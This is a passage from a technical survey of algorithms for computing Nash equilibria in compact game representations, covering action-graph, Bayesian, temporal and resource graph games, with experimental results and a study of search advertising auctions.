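If spot 1 is in A's guessed support, the system also contains V = v, where v is A's equilibrium payoff. Otherwise it contains V ≤ v. The 20 equations above replace a single equation that contains 125 products. With 20 vendors, 1,540 equations replace a single equation that contains 1.9 × 10¹³ products.

Thompson and colleagues prove that the whole system has size O(n²m²ℓ²), since there are at most nm expected payoffs, and each needs n rounds of at most ℓ equations with at most ℓm terms each. The bound can be tightened to O(n²m²ℓ) because each configuration in one round contributes at most m terms to the next, so a round has at most ℓm terms in total.

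The third change skips equivalent guesses. If A and B are of the same type, "A at spot 1, B at spot 2" and "A at spot 2, B at spot 1" are the same guess with the names swapped. The program puts the possible supports in a fixed order and never gives a player a support that comes before the one it gave to an earlier player of the same type. This reduces the beach game's guesses from 923,521 to 46,376. With 20 vendors, it reduces them from about 7 × 10²⁹ to about 5 × 10¹³.

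If the number of types and the number of actions per player are fixed, the number of remaining guesses is polynomial in the number of players. The program then finds a pure equilibrium, if one exists, in polynomial time, but so does checking every configuration.

### Doubly or singly exponential

Thompson and colleagues conclude that their changes reduce the worst-case time from doubly to singly exponential. They assume a solver that takes time proportional to 2ˣ on a system of length x. The direct system has length exponential in ℓ, so the solver takes doubly exponential time on it, whereas the new system has length polynomial in ℓ.

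This comparison of two upper bounds doesn't prove that the original program is slow. Thompson and colleagues also argue that the direct system requires doubly exponential time unless P = NP, because solving polynomial systems is NP-hard. But P ≠ NP would only rule out an algorithm that solves all such systems in polynomial time. An algorithm might still solve systems of length x in time x^(log x), which is 2^(ℓ²) for a system of length 2^ℓ and therefore not doubly exponential.

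The direct system is also unusual because it is very long but has few unknowns. For 20 vendors, the unknowns are 100 probabilities and 20 payoffs. The known general algorithms for polynomial systems take time exponential in the number of unknowns but only polynomial in the number and degree of the polynomials. *Exclusion Method for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Games* (Berg and Sandholm, 2017) cites a method by Richard Lipton and Evangelos Markakis that works on the normal form and takes time polynomial in n^(nm). For 20 vendors, n^(nm) is 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰.

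For these 20 vendors, the new system has about 590,000 equations and nearly as many extra unknowns, so the assumed solver would take more than 10¹⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps. Both numbers are too large to be practical, but the direct system has the better guarantee. The new system needs exponentially less memory, which matters because the direct one is too large to write down. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on typical running times depends on the solver.

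### Experiments

Thompson and colleagues tested their program on 11 families of games. Nine came from GAMUT, with ten players, ten actions each and at most five neighbours per action. The other two modelled advertising auctions with ten bidders and up to 11 bids each. They generated 50 games per family, or 200 where the running times varied too much for a clear comparison, and stopped every run after 12 hours. They compared their program with the original support enumeration program, reading its payoffs from the action graph, and with the action-graph versions of the global Newton method and simplicial subdivision. The table gives mean times in seconds, with unfinished runs counted as 43,200 seconds.

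| Family | Support enumeration, adapted | Support enumeration, original | Global Newton | Simplicial subdivision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop | 18 | 5,032 | 3,310 | 363 |
| Ice cream vendors | 132 | 957 | 152 | 0.4 |
| Job market | 249 | 6,071 | 373 | 1,536 |
| First-price advertising auction | 7,520 | 10,878 | 76 | 10,751 |
| Second-price advertising auction | 45 | 97 | 723 | 735 |
| Symmetric, random graph | 68 | 7,005 | 10,581 | 5,188 |
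| Symmetric, road graph | 441 | 32,103 | 41,815 | 9,508 |
| Symmetric, small-world graph | 597 | 31,751 | 28,195 | 4,666 |
| Graphical game, random graph | 11,953 | 20,470 | 24,337 | 27,003 |
| Graphical game, road graph | 3,245 | 32,052 | 43,200 | 43,200 |
| Graphical game, small-world graph | 11,356 | 29,862 | 43,200 | 40,678 |

The adapted program had the lowest mean time in nine families. It had a higher mean time than simplicial subdivision on the ice cream games, almost all of which were easy for both, and than the global Newton method on the first-price auctions. It was faster on average than the original program in every family, by a factor between 1.45 and 280. The original was sometimes faster on games that both solved in under a second.

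As in the earlier tests, pure equilibria explain much of the result. In seven families, more than 90% of the games had one, and the adapted program finished on every such game. It ran out of time mostly on the first-price auctions and the three kinds of graphical game, where pure equilibria were rarest. The speedups on games with a pure equilibrium must come from the dominance test and the skipped guesses, because the program never reaches the equations on those games.

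Simplicial subdivision was faster on the games that both it and the adapted program solved within ten minutes, averaging 13 seconds compared with the adapted program's 108. On the remaining games, the adapted program finished 88% of the time and simplicial subdivision 23%. Each of the three adapted methods was hundreds of times faster than the other two on at least a few games, so Thompson and colleagues suggest using all three together.

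They also searched for all pure equilibria in 20 games from each family. The program listed them in under a minute for every auction game. A list of all mixed equilibria would be less reliable, because they solved the equations with MINOS, a general-purpose optimiser that searches locally and can miss solutions.

An earlier test of skipping equivalent guesses gave much smaller gains. In a course project, *Exploiting k-symmetry for support enumeration on Action-Graph Games*, Leung (2009) ran an early version of the program with and without this change on 860 games with 6 to 10 players and 5 to 12 actions. The change made the program slightly but consistently faster on games with symmetric players, and the gain was larger for games that took longer. It made no difference on the auction games, which have no symmetric players.

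Leung also couldn't show that the early version was faster than support enumeration on the normal form, and suspected a mistake in the program or the analysis. The dominance test may be another cause. The test Leung describes computes the whole set of possible configurations, and Thompson and colleagues later found that tests of this kind are often slower than brute force.

### Finding every equilibrium

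In games with many equilibria, people often want the whole list. Some programs search all the supports with solvers designed to find every solution of a polynomial system. Herings and Peeters (2005), in *A globally convergent algorithm to compute all Nash equilibria for n-person games*, proposed this for generic games, meaning games without special coincidences among the payoffs. Turocy (2007), in *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games*, combined Gambit with PHCpack, a program that finds all isolated solutions of a polynomial system, and measured the time on games with random payoffs:

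| Game | Supports left after pruning | Equilibria found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 2 actions each | 3 | 2 | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 players, 2 actions each | 55 | 7 | 5 seconds |
| 8 players, 2 actions each | 3,123 | 78 | 14 hours |
| 3 players, 3 actions each | 55 | 5 | 2 seconds |
| 3 players, 5 actions each | 12,617 | 28 | 1.9 hours |

These are averages on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4. Most of the time was spent on solutions that were not equilibria. In the games with three players and five actions, PHCpack found about 94,000 of these for every 28 equilibria, because it does not require probabilities to be non-negative.

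A game's payoffs can rule out many supports and so shorten the search. Turocy describes a cost-sharing game with four players who each choose one of 21 levels of demand. The payoffs imply that a player can randomise only between two adjacent levels, which leaves 20 mixed supports per player instead of about two million. Turocy and two co-authors used the search to show that no equilibrium involved randomising, and later proved this for the general case.

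Gambit's current program, `gambit-enumpoly`, tries supports in the order proposed by Porter and colleagues. According to Gambit's *Equilibrium computation*, the program repeatedly divides the strategies on each support into cells until every cell contains at most one equilibrium. It limits the number of cells to avoid running forever on difficult supports, so it may miss equilibria there.

The method assumes that equilibria are isolated points, and Gambit labels a support "singular" if the equations break this assumption. The beach game breaks it because the guess in which B mixes between spots 2 and 3 has a line of solutions, so no finite list of points can contain every equilibrium of that game.

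Other recent methods are guaranteed to find an equilibrium without guessing supports. Berg and Sandholm's program divides the space of mixed strategies into boxes and calculates the most that any player could gain by deviating at the centre of each box. This gain can change only at a limited rate, so if it is large enough relative to the size of the box, the box contains no equilibrium and the program discards it. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half. It found an approximate equilibrium in all their GAMUT games, whereas each of the six Gambit programs they tested failed on some. But it took nearly ten hours on average on random graphical games with just three players and three actions each.

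Černý and colleagues write the conditions for all supports as a single system, in which each action's probability times its shortfall from the player's equilibrium payoff must be zero. They solve it by branch and bound, which splits the range of possible probabilities and discards parts that cannot contain a solution. Their program solved all 96 random graphical games in their tests within an hour, while two earlier methods with the same guarantee solved 19 and 20. The games had at most six players, because the program needs the full payoff table.

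No algorithm can list all equilibria quickly if there are exponentially many. *lrsNash*, a program for two-player games, lists the corners of a geometric shape defined by the payoffs, then looks for pairs of corners that form equilibria. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) constructs games in which all or nearly all of these corners are equilibrium strategies, so in general no method can find every equilibrium faster than listing the corners.

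## Private information, several stages and very large action sets

The algorithms so far assume that the players know all the payoffs, that they each move once and at the same time, and that there are few enough actions to give each one a node. A real beach vendor may not know what equipment the competitors have, may arrive after others have set up, or may own ten carts and have millions of ways to place them. Three extensions of action-graph games each drop one of these assumptions.

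### Private types

In a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, each player learns something privately before choosing an action. Game theorists call this information the player's type, but "private type" is clearer here because "player type" already means a class of interchangeable players. All players know the probability of each private type. A strategy gives a probability distribution over actions for each private type. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their own strategy, whatever their private type.

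Suppose each of the four beach vendors has a heavy cart with probability 1/4 and a light one otherwise, and only that vendor knows which. A heavy cart can reach only spots 1 and 2, next to the car park.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Bayesian Action-Graph Games*, define a game in which a player's private type determines which nodes the player can choose, and different types may share nodes. A vendor at spot 2 earns the same with either cart, so heavy and light carts share the nodes for spots 1 and 2, and the game still needs only 80 payoffs. If heavy carts also cost money to move, the two types would need separate nodes, which amounts to a separate graph for each type. Function nodes that count the vendors at each spot and the spots next to it, across both copies, would keep this game at 70 payoffs.

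To find an equilibrium, Jiang and Leyton-Brown use the agent form, an ordinary game with one player for each private type of each original player. The agent form of the cart game has eight players, four with two actions and four with five. The payoff of "vendor A with a heavy cart" is what A expects to earn when A's cart is heavy. The Nash equilibria of the agent form are exactly the Bayes-Nash equilibria of the original game.

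Another conversion, the induced normal form, keeps the four players but makes each action a complete plan, such as "spot 1 if my cart is heavy, spot 4 if it is light". Each vendor has 2 × 5 = 10 plans. Writing out the payoff table is impractical for either conversion, but the action graph can represent the agent form without one.

| Representation of the cart game | Payoffs with 4 vendors | Payoffs with 20 vendors |
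|---|---|---|
| Induced normal form | 40,000 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Agent form as a table | 80,000 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Bayesian action graph | 80 | 5,040 |

Computing expected payoffs takes one extra step, averaging each opponent's strategy over that opponent's private types. If a vendor has a heavy cart with probability 1/4 and a light one otherwise, and goes to spot 1 with probability 0.5 when the cart is heavy and 0.14 when it is light, the vendor is there with probability 1/4 × 0.5 + 3/4 × 0.14 = 0.23. The program can then treat this vendor as one without private information and add the players one at a time as usual. If the private types are independent and any function nodes are contribution-independent, the running time is polynomial in the length of the game's description.

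The averaging also leads to an equilibrium of the cart game. In one equilibrium without carts, all four vendors choose spots 1 to 5 with probabilities of about 0.230, 0.175, 0.190, 0.175 and 0.230. The average probabilities stay the same if heavy carts go to spots 1 and 2 equally often and light carts choose the five spots with probabilities of about 0.14, 0.07, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.31. Every spot then gives the same expected payoff, so no vendor can gain by moving. This method fails if the probability of a heavy cart exceeds 0.405, because heavy carts alone would make spots 1 and 2 too crowded.

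Private types can also be correlated. If one wholesaler supplies all the vendors with carts from a mostly heavy or a mostly light batch, a vendor's own cart gives some information about the others' carts. The program can then compute the vendor's expected payoff for each batch and weight the results by how likely each batch is, given the vendor's own cart. In general, a Bayesian network describes how the types are related. The program splits each count into running totals, and the computation takes polynomial time if the resulting network has bounded treewidth. The file format described in Gambit's *The Bayesian action graph game (.bagg) format* allows only independent private types.

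Joseph Howson and Robert Rosenthal showed in 1974 that the agent form of a two-player Bayesian game is a polymatrix game, because each player's payoff is a weighted sum over the opponent's possible private types. A variant of the Lemke–Howson algorithm can solve such games. The reduction fails with three or more players, because a payoff then depends on the actions of several opponents at once.

In his thesis, Jiang reports tests on coffee shop games in which each player has a private cost of opening a shop. He ran the global Newton method on the action graph, the agent form stored as a table, and the induced normal form, with ten random games of each size and a ten-hour limit. The action-graph version was much faster on every series of games, and the other two ran out of memory as the games grew. With five players, two private types and six blocks, the agent form has about 2.8 billion payoffs,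 or 22 GB, while the action graph stores about 420 payoffs. With simplicial subdivision, the table version ran out of memory beyond four players.

These games need a finite list of private types. In many auction models, a bidder's valuation can be any number in a range, so one has to round the valuations first or use a different method.

### Moves over time

Games with several moves are usually represented as a tree with a branch for every possible sequence of choices. *Temporal Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer, 2009) gives the example of twenty cars approaching a three-lane tollbooth in four waves of five. The drivers in each wave choose lanes at the same time, after seeing how many cars have already used each lane. A driver's payoff falls with the number of cars that chose the same lane earlier or in the same wave. The tree for this game has 3²⁰ endpoints, or about 3.5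 billion.

In 2001, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams, a more compact alternative. Each diagram has a node for every decision, random event and payoff. Edges into a payoff show which decisions and events determine it, and edges into a decision show what the player knows when making it. These diagrams save space when each payoff depends on few other nodes, as in a graphical game. But any earlier driver might have chosen the same lane, so the payoff table for a driver in the last wave would cover all twenty decisions and have 3²⁰ entries.

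A temporal action-graph game plays an action-graph game at each time step, and the counts on the nodes carry over from one step to the next. Its description lists:

- the decisions, each with its player, time, available actions and the counts, random events or earlier decisions that the player can see;
- the random events, with probabilities that may depend on the counts;
- a payoff function for each action and time step, which depends on the counts at neighbouring actions so far and may depend on random events;
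- the time steps at which each decision earns a payoff.

The tollbooth game has three nodes, one for each lane, and each node needs one payoff for each possible count. The count in a lane can reach 5, 10, 15 and 20 after the first, second, third and fourth waves, so the game needs 3 × (5 + 10 + 15 + 20) = 150 payoffs. Any influence diagram can be converted into a temporal action-graph game of about the same size, but direct translation in the other direction can make the description exponentially longer.

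Partial observation is also easier to describe with counts. In another example, two ice cream vendors set up on a beach each day, and each vendor can see only the earlier stands at or next to where that vendor lives, so which competitors a vendor sees depends on where they went. An influence diagram can't express this naturally because its edges come from particular players' decisions. In the temporal action graph, the vendor observes the counts at a few nodes.

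A strategy gives a probability distribution over actions for each thing the player might observe. A driver in the last wave could see 136 combinations of lane counts, so their strategy consists of 136 distributions over three lanes.

Expected payoffs are harder to compute here because later players react to earlier ones, so the players' choices are no longer independent. Suppose vendors A and B set up on the five-spot beach in the morning, and C and D arrive at noon, see how many vendors are at each spot, and choose their own spots. All four earn the usual beach payoff at the end of the day. A stands at spot 1, and B chooses spot 1 or spot 5 with equal probability. If A and B share spot 1, C and D each choose spot 3 or 5 with equal probability. Otherwise they each choose spot 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability.

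| Morning counts at spots 1 to 5 | Probability | Number of vendors at spot 2 after noon | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0,0,0,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 6 |
| (1,0,0,0,1) | 1/2 | 2/3 on average | 11.33 |

A's expected payoff is about 8.67. Given the morning counts, C and D choose independently, so the program can add them one at a time, then average over the morning counts. It can't merge spots 3, 4 and 5 in the morning, even though they don't affect A's payoff, because C and D look at those spots before choosing.

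In general, the program moves through the time steps and keeps only the joint distribution of the quantities that affect later steps, which are mostly the current counts. In the tollbooth, 136 probabilities summarise the first three waves, which could have played out in 3¹⁵ ways. The program runs in polynomial time if it carries forward a bounded number of quantities at each step and the random events at each step form a network of bounded treewidth. The first condition fails if a player must remember many earlier decisions.

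Jiang and colleagues compared this method with a standard algorithm for Bayesian networks by timing how long each took to compute expected payoffs for 100 random sets of strategies. With three lanes and five cars per wave, the standard algorithm ran out of memory with more than one wave. It handled five waves when the network split the counts into running totals. The new method took 1,279 seconds for 14 waves, about as long as the standard algorithm with running totals took for five, and had enough memory for 20.

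Jiang and colleagues didn't compute any equilibria. In 2002, Govindan and Wilson published a path-following method for games with several moves, which Blum and colleagues later adapted to influence diagrams. The path-following method mostly needs probabilities and expected payoffs, which Jiang and colleagues' new method can compute, but they found no public program for it to build on.

A larger obstacle is the players' memory. An equilibrium in strategies of this kind is certain to exist if players never forget what they did and saw. But a vendor with such a memory who chooses among five spots every day for ten days needs a separate distribution on the last day for each of 5⁹ = 1,953,125 histories of their own choices, even before counting what they saw. A compact description of the payoffs doesn't shorten the strategies. The tollbooth example and Bayesian games avoid this problem because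 each player moves only once.

### Choosing sets of resources

Suppose 20 vendors each place ten carts on a beach with 50 spots, and no vendor may put two carts within two spots of each other. Each vendor has about 64.5 million legal arrangements, and an action-graph game would need a node for each one. A driver crossing a city grid of 20 by 20 blocks without detours has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ routes, although the grid has only 840 street segments.

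Jiang and colleagues introduced resource graph games in 2017. The nodes are resources, such as spots or street segments, and each player chooses a set of them. As in an action-graph game, a resource's payoff function depends on how many players choose each resource in its neighbourhood. A player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the resources they chose. An action-graph game is the special case in which every player chooses exactly one resource, and a congestion game is the special case in which the only edges are self-edges.

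An arrangement of carts is a list of 50 zeros and ones, where xⱼ = 1 means that there is a cart at spot j. Linear constraints describe which lists are legal:

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀ = 10, and xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁ + xⱼ₊₂ ≤ 1 for j = 1 to 48.

Together with the limits 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1, these constraints define a polytope, a region with flat sides, whose points with whole-number coordinates are the legal arrangements. These few constraints and the same 74,340 payoffs as when every vendor had one cart describe the whole game. For the driver, the constraints require one unit of traffic to leave the starting point and arrive at the destination, and the traffic entering each crossing in between to equal the traffic leaving it.

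Players receive payoffs only from resources they choose, but in a security game the defender loses when an attacker hits an unprotected target. The defender therefore gets two nodes for each target, "protected" and "unprotected", and a constraint requires choosing exactly one of them. With 100 targets and ten guards, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to place the guards, but the graph has only 300 nodes, 200 for the defender and 100 for the attacker.

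A mixed strategy over 64.5 million arrangements is also too long to write down. An algorithm can instead store only the 50 marginals, which are the probabilities that the vendor has a cart at each spot. The marginals are sufficient if the game is multilinear, which means every payoff is linear in each player's marginals when the other players' marginals are fixed.

Without the spacing rule, the marginals may not determine the expected payoff of a vendor with two carts. Choosing spots {1,2} or {3,4} with equal probability gives the same marginals as choosing {1,3} or {2,4}. But the first strategy always puts the carts next to each other, which lowers the vendor's payoff by 2, and the second never does. A resource graph game is multilinear if no player can choose two resources from the same neighbourhood, counting a resource as part of its own neighbourhood. The spacing rule guarantees this.

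On a beach with five spots, the rule allows a vendor with two carts only the arrangements {1,4}, {1,5} and {2,5}. Suppose vendors A and B each have two carts, and B chooses {1,4} or {2,5} with equal probability. B then has a cart at each of spots 1, 2, 4 and 5 with probability 1/2. If A chooses {1,4}, the cart at spot 1 earns 6 if B is there too and 11 if B is at spot 2, so its expected earnings are 8.5. The cart at spot 4 also has expected earnings of 8.5, so A's expected total is 17. The two carts' earnings are perfectly correlated, but this doesn't affect the expected value of their sum. With more vendors, the player-by-player method gives the expected payoff at each spot, because each opponent has at most one cart in that spot's neighbourhood.

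Marginals are useful only if some mixture of legal arrangements produces them. Suppose a vendor can use at most one of three spots because they are close together, but the constraints only limit each pair of spots to one cart. The marginals (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) satisfy all three constraints, although they would require 1.5 carts on average. To rule out such cases, all corners of the polytope must have whole-number coordinates. They do if the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, as it is for the spacing rule and for routes. The program can then turn any marginals into a mixture of a few legal arrangements.

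Linear programming can also check a best response without going through the arrangements. It gives each constraint a weight, so that the weights of the constraints on a spot add up to at least the spot's expected payoff. No arrangement can then earn more than the sum of each weight times its constraint's limit. In the game with two vendors, let the weight be 6 for the total number of carts, 2.5 for the spacing rule on spots 1 to 3, 0 for the one on spots 2 to 4, and 2.5 for the one on spots 3 to 5. Against B's strategy, the expected payoff is 8.5 on spots 1, 2, 4 and 5 and 11 on spot 3, and the weights on each spot add up to exactly its payoff. A can therefore earn at most 2 × 6 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 17. All three arrangements earn 17, so if both vendors play B's strategy, they are in equilibrium.

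*An FPTAS for Computing Nash Equilibrium in Resource Graph Games* (Chan and Jiang, 2018) uses such prices to extend the approximation scheme for symmetric action-graph games with few player types and low treewidth. Its program rounds the marginals and the prices, which replace the single target payoff, then passes tables of possible values through a tree decomposition. It works for symmetric multilinear games in which the resource graph has bounded treewidth after adding a node for each constraint and joining resources that affect the same payoff. The beach with carts has treewidth at most 4 in this sense, however long it is.

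If a game isn't multilinear, Jiang and colleagues add a node for each combination of resources that a player might choose within one neighbourhood, such as "spots 1 and 2 together". The new game is multilinear and, if the in-degree is bounded, has only polynomially more nodes. Expected payoffs remain easy to compute, but finding a best response can become NP-hard because the new polytope may need exponentially many constraints. Finding one takes polynomial time if the resource graph with its constraint nodes has bounded treewidth and in-degree.

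If a program can compute best responses and expected payoffs in a multilinear game in polynomial time, it can also find an exact coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, and finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is in PPAD. These results are theoretical, and Jiang and colleagues reported no running times and listed practical algorithms for finding Nash equilibria as an open problem. A year earlier, Jiang had described a preliminary program that was not yet part of Gambit.

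The same idea appears in work on Colonel Blotto games, in which commanders divide their troops among battlefields. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) represents each allocation as a path through a graph whose nodes record the number of troops used so far. With 100 troops and ten battlefields, there are about 4.3 × 10¹² allocations, but the graph has only about 41,000 edges. A mixed strategy becomes a flow through this graph, and the flow is enough to compute expected payoffs.

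### Correlated equilibria with too many actions to list

A correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time when a game lists all its actions and expected payoffs are easy to compute. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden asked what happens when players have exponentially many actions. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues answered this for multilinear games. They proved that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard when players choose points in polytopes defined by explicit constraints, even if the number of players is fixed.

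The proof starts from a game in which one player chooses a point x and tries to match the other's point y, while the other tries to match f(x), where f is a continuous function. In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so finding one means finding a fixed point of f, which is PPAD-hard. A mediator has more freedom, because each recommended x only has to be an average of the values of f at recommended points. For example, if f rotates a disc, it can map three evenly spaced points on a circle to one another without fixing any of them.

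To remove this freedom, the proof makes the players handle several copies of f that move each point x a small fraction of the way towards f(x), with a different fraction in each copy. The same pattern of recommendations has to work for all the copies at once, which is possible only if some recommended point is close to a fixed point of f.

The theorem covers equilibria that a mediator can write down as a list of polynomially many profiles. It needs no assumption when the error is exponentially small, but it assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture when the error shrinks only polynomially. Polynomial-time algorithms already exist for any fixed error. The theorem doesn't directly cover resource graph games, because their strategies are lists of zeros and ones, while the polytopes in the proof have corners with fractional coordinates.

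Polynomial-time algorithms can still find weaker kinds of equilibrium, including coarse correlated equilibria and those in which players may deviate only by linear functions.

The complexity of finding a correlated equilibrium in games with several moves, such as the tollbooth, is still open. Players could try to approach one by repeating the game and learning, but each player's swap regret must then become small, meaning that consistently replacing some of their past strategies with others would have gained them little. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that in some games with several moves, any learning rule needs exponentially many rounds to guarantee small swap regret for an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, however much computing power the player has.

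## Uses in advertising auctions and elections

The earlier experiments mostly used games invented to test algorithms. In two studies, researchers used the algorithms to learn about rules that people really use. They solved thousands of games modelled on search advertising auctions and elections, then looked at what the equilibria had in common.

### Three ways to sell an advertisement

Search engines auction the positions for advertisements on a results page. Each advertiser submits a single bid, higher-ranked advertisers get higher positions, and advertisers pay only when a user clicks. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Computational analysis of perfect-information position auctions*, compared the three pricing rules that search engines have used on a large scale:

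- In the generalised first-price auction, which Overture and Yahoo! used from 1997 to 2002, the highest bidder gets the top position, the second-highest gets the next, and so on. Everyone pays their own bid.
- The unweighted generalised second-price auction, which Yahoo! used from 2002 to 2007, ranks bidders in the same way, but each pays the next-highest bid.
- The weighted generalised second-price auction, which Google, Microsoft and later Yahoo! adopted, multiplies each bid by a quality score and ranks bidders by the product. Each pays the smallest bid that would have kept their position.

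Thompson and Leyton-Brown model the quality score as the probability that a user would click on the ad in the top position. With three invented bidders, the rules work like this:

| Bidder | Bid | Quality | First price | Second price, unweighted | Second price, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 1st, pays 4 | 1st, pays 3 | 2nd, pays 2 |
| B | 3 | 0.2 | 2nd, pays 3 | 2nd, pays 1 | 1st, pays 2 |
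| C | 1 | 0.2 | 3rd, pays 1 | 3rd, pays 0 | 3rd, pays 0 |

Under the weighted rule, B's score of 0.6 beats A's 0.4. B would need a bid of 2 to match A's score, so B pays 2 per click.

### Encoding rank and price

In an advertising auction, any bidder can outbid any other, so the graphical game connects every pair of players and is as large as the normal form. But a bidder's payoff doesn't depend on who outbids them or by how much. For each possible bid, Thompson and Leyton-Brown add one function node that counts the higher bids and another that counts the equal bids. In second-price auctions, a third node gives the next-highest bid, which sets the price. Sums and maxima are contribution-independent, so the player-by-player method still works.

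Suppose three bidders can each bid 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in an unweighted second-price auction, and the three positions get 9, 6 and 3 clicks. The normal form has 3 × 5³ = 375 payoffs. If a click is worth 4 to bidder A, the whole table for A's bid of 2 looks like this:

| Others bidding more than 2 | Others bidding 2 | Next bid below is 0 | Next bid below is 1 | Nobody below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 27 | – |
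| 0 | 1 | 21 | 18 | – |
| 0 | 2 | – | – | 14 |
| 1 | 0 | 24 | 18 | – |
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | 12 |

The 21 is an average because the auction breaks ties at random. If A wins the tie, A gets 9 clicks at a price of 2 and earns 18. Otherwise A gets 6 clicks at a price of 0 and earns 24.

These nine payoffs cover all 25 combinations of the other two bids. A's tables for bids of 0 to 4 have 3, 6, 9, 12 and 9 entries, so the game needs 3 × 39 = 117 payoffs for the three bidders. A first-price auction needs only 72, because a bidder's own bid determines the price.

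The savings grow quickly with the size of the auction. With five bidders and 30 possible bids, the normal form has 121.5 million payoffs, while the action graph has 21,610. Quality scores create more distinct prices, but the action graph for the weighted auction still has fewer than 70,000 payoffs. With n bidders and m possible bids, the number of payoffs in the action graph grows at most in proportion to n³m for first-price auctions and n⁴m² for second-price auctions.

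The encoding gets larger if an ad's clicks depend on which ads appear above it. Each action then needs separate nodes for every opponent to record whether that opponent's bid is higher or equal, and the tables grow exponentially with the number of bidders. Describing such a bidder's preferences can take 2ⁿ numbers, so the action graph is only about quadratically larger than its input.

### Seven models of what a click is worth

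Economists disagree about how clicks and their value depend on position. Thompson and Leyton-Brown used seven published models:

- Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2007) assume that higher positions get more clicks, that all ads get the same number in a given position, and that a click is worth the same to a bidder everywhere.
- Varian (2007) adds quality, so that an ad's clicks are a number for the position times a number for the ad.
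- Blumrosen, Hartline and Nong (2008) assume that clicks lower down are worth more, because users who click there are more likely to buy.
- Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm (2008) give each bidder a favourite position and let the value of a click fall with distance from it.
- In the cascade model, users read from the top and may stop after any ad, so a bad ad can cost those below it clicks.
- The hybrid model combines the cascade with Varian's position effects.
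- Gomes, Immorlica and Markakis (2009) let an ad's clicks depend in almost any way on the set of ads above it.

Thompson and Leyton-Brown drew values from uniform distributions and from log-normal distributions that earlier researchers had fitted to real data. The model of Benisch and colleagues has its own distribution, which brought the total to 13. For each distribution, Thompson and Leyton-Brown drew 200 sets of bidders and ran each set through all three auctions, producing 7,800 games with five bidders, five positions and 30 bid levels.

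One study of advertising auctions used support enumeration to list every pure equilibrium. To sample mixed equilibria, it ran simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method ten times each per game, with a limit of five minutes per run. The computation took about 15 months of processor time. Bidders could not bid more than a click was worth to them (rounded up), which excluded some implausible equilibria.

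For comparison, they used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each bidder pays the value that the others lose because that bidder takes part. Bidding one's true value is then optimal, and the ads appear in the order with the highest total value.

### Better ads, uncertain revenue

An auction's efficiency is the advertisers' total value from their positions, as a share of the highest total possible. The table shows the efficiency of the median equilibrium, averaged over games. Values are drawn uniformly, except in the model of Benisch and colleagues, which has its own distribution. The last row uses figures from an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2014).

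| Model | First price | Second price, unweighted | Second price, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 97.9% | 99.8% | the same auction |
| Varian | 83.0% | 82.6% | 99.9% |
| Blumrosen and colleagues | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Benisch and colleagues | 83.5% | 90.2% | the same auction |
| Cascade | 83.7% | 81.9% | 94.7% |
| Hybrid | 82.1% | 81.2% | 98.7% |
| Gomes and colleagues | 82.9% | 82.8% | 95.0% |

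The weighted auction does best in every row where it differs from the unweighted one. The first-price figures are less reliable, because the solvers found an equilibrium in only 1,068 of those 1,400 games. First-price auctions often have no pure equilibrium when bids are discrete. Thompson and Leyton-Brown worried that the unsolved games might differ from the rest, so their significance tests used the best or worst possible result for each unsolved game.

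In the cascade model with five positions, equilibrium efficiency can in theory be as low as 20%, but in the sampled games the weighted auction's efficiency never fell below 50% and was almost always above 80%.

The low numbers for the model of Blumrosen and colleagues are partly due to restricting bids to whole numbers. If clicks at the top are worth less than the smallest nonzero bid, everyone may bid zero and no ads appear. A version of VCG with equally coarse bids reached 91.6%.

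For revenue, the choice of equilibrium matters more than the choice of auction. In Varian's model with log-normal values, the figures for the median equilibrium are as follows, with the worst and best equilibria in brackets:

| Auction | Efficiency | Clicks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 92% | 84% | 33% |
| Second price, unweighted | 94% (81–99%) | 85% (75–92%) | 36% (19–56%) |
| Second price, weighted | 99.7% (94–100%) | 94% (88–98%) | 33% (17–49%) |
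| VCG | 100% | 94% | 35% |

Clicks are measured as a share of the highest possible number, and revenue as a share of the highest possible total value. Going by the medians, a search engine that switched from the unweighted to the weighted auction would lose about a tenth of its revenue and gain about a tenth more clicks. This fits the idea that search engines adopted weights to keep users and advertisers, although the study can't show why they did so.

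One bidder envies another if they would rather have the other's position at the other's price. Earlier theory concentrated on envy-free equilibria, which in the models of Edelman and of Varian are efficient and bring in at least as much revenue as VCG. Most of the discretised games had no envy-free equilibrium, though most had hundreds or thousands of pure equilibria. Most of those pure equilibria brought in less revenue than VCG. In the log-normal Varian games, total envy in the median equilibrium, as a share of the highest possible total value, was about 6% in the weighted auction, 17% in the unweighted auction and 15% in the first-price auction.

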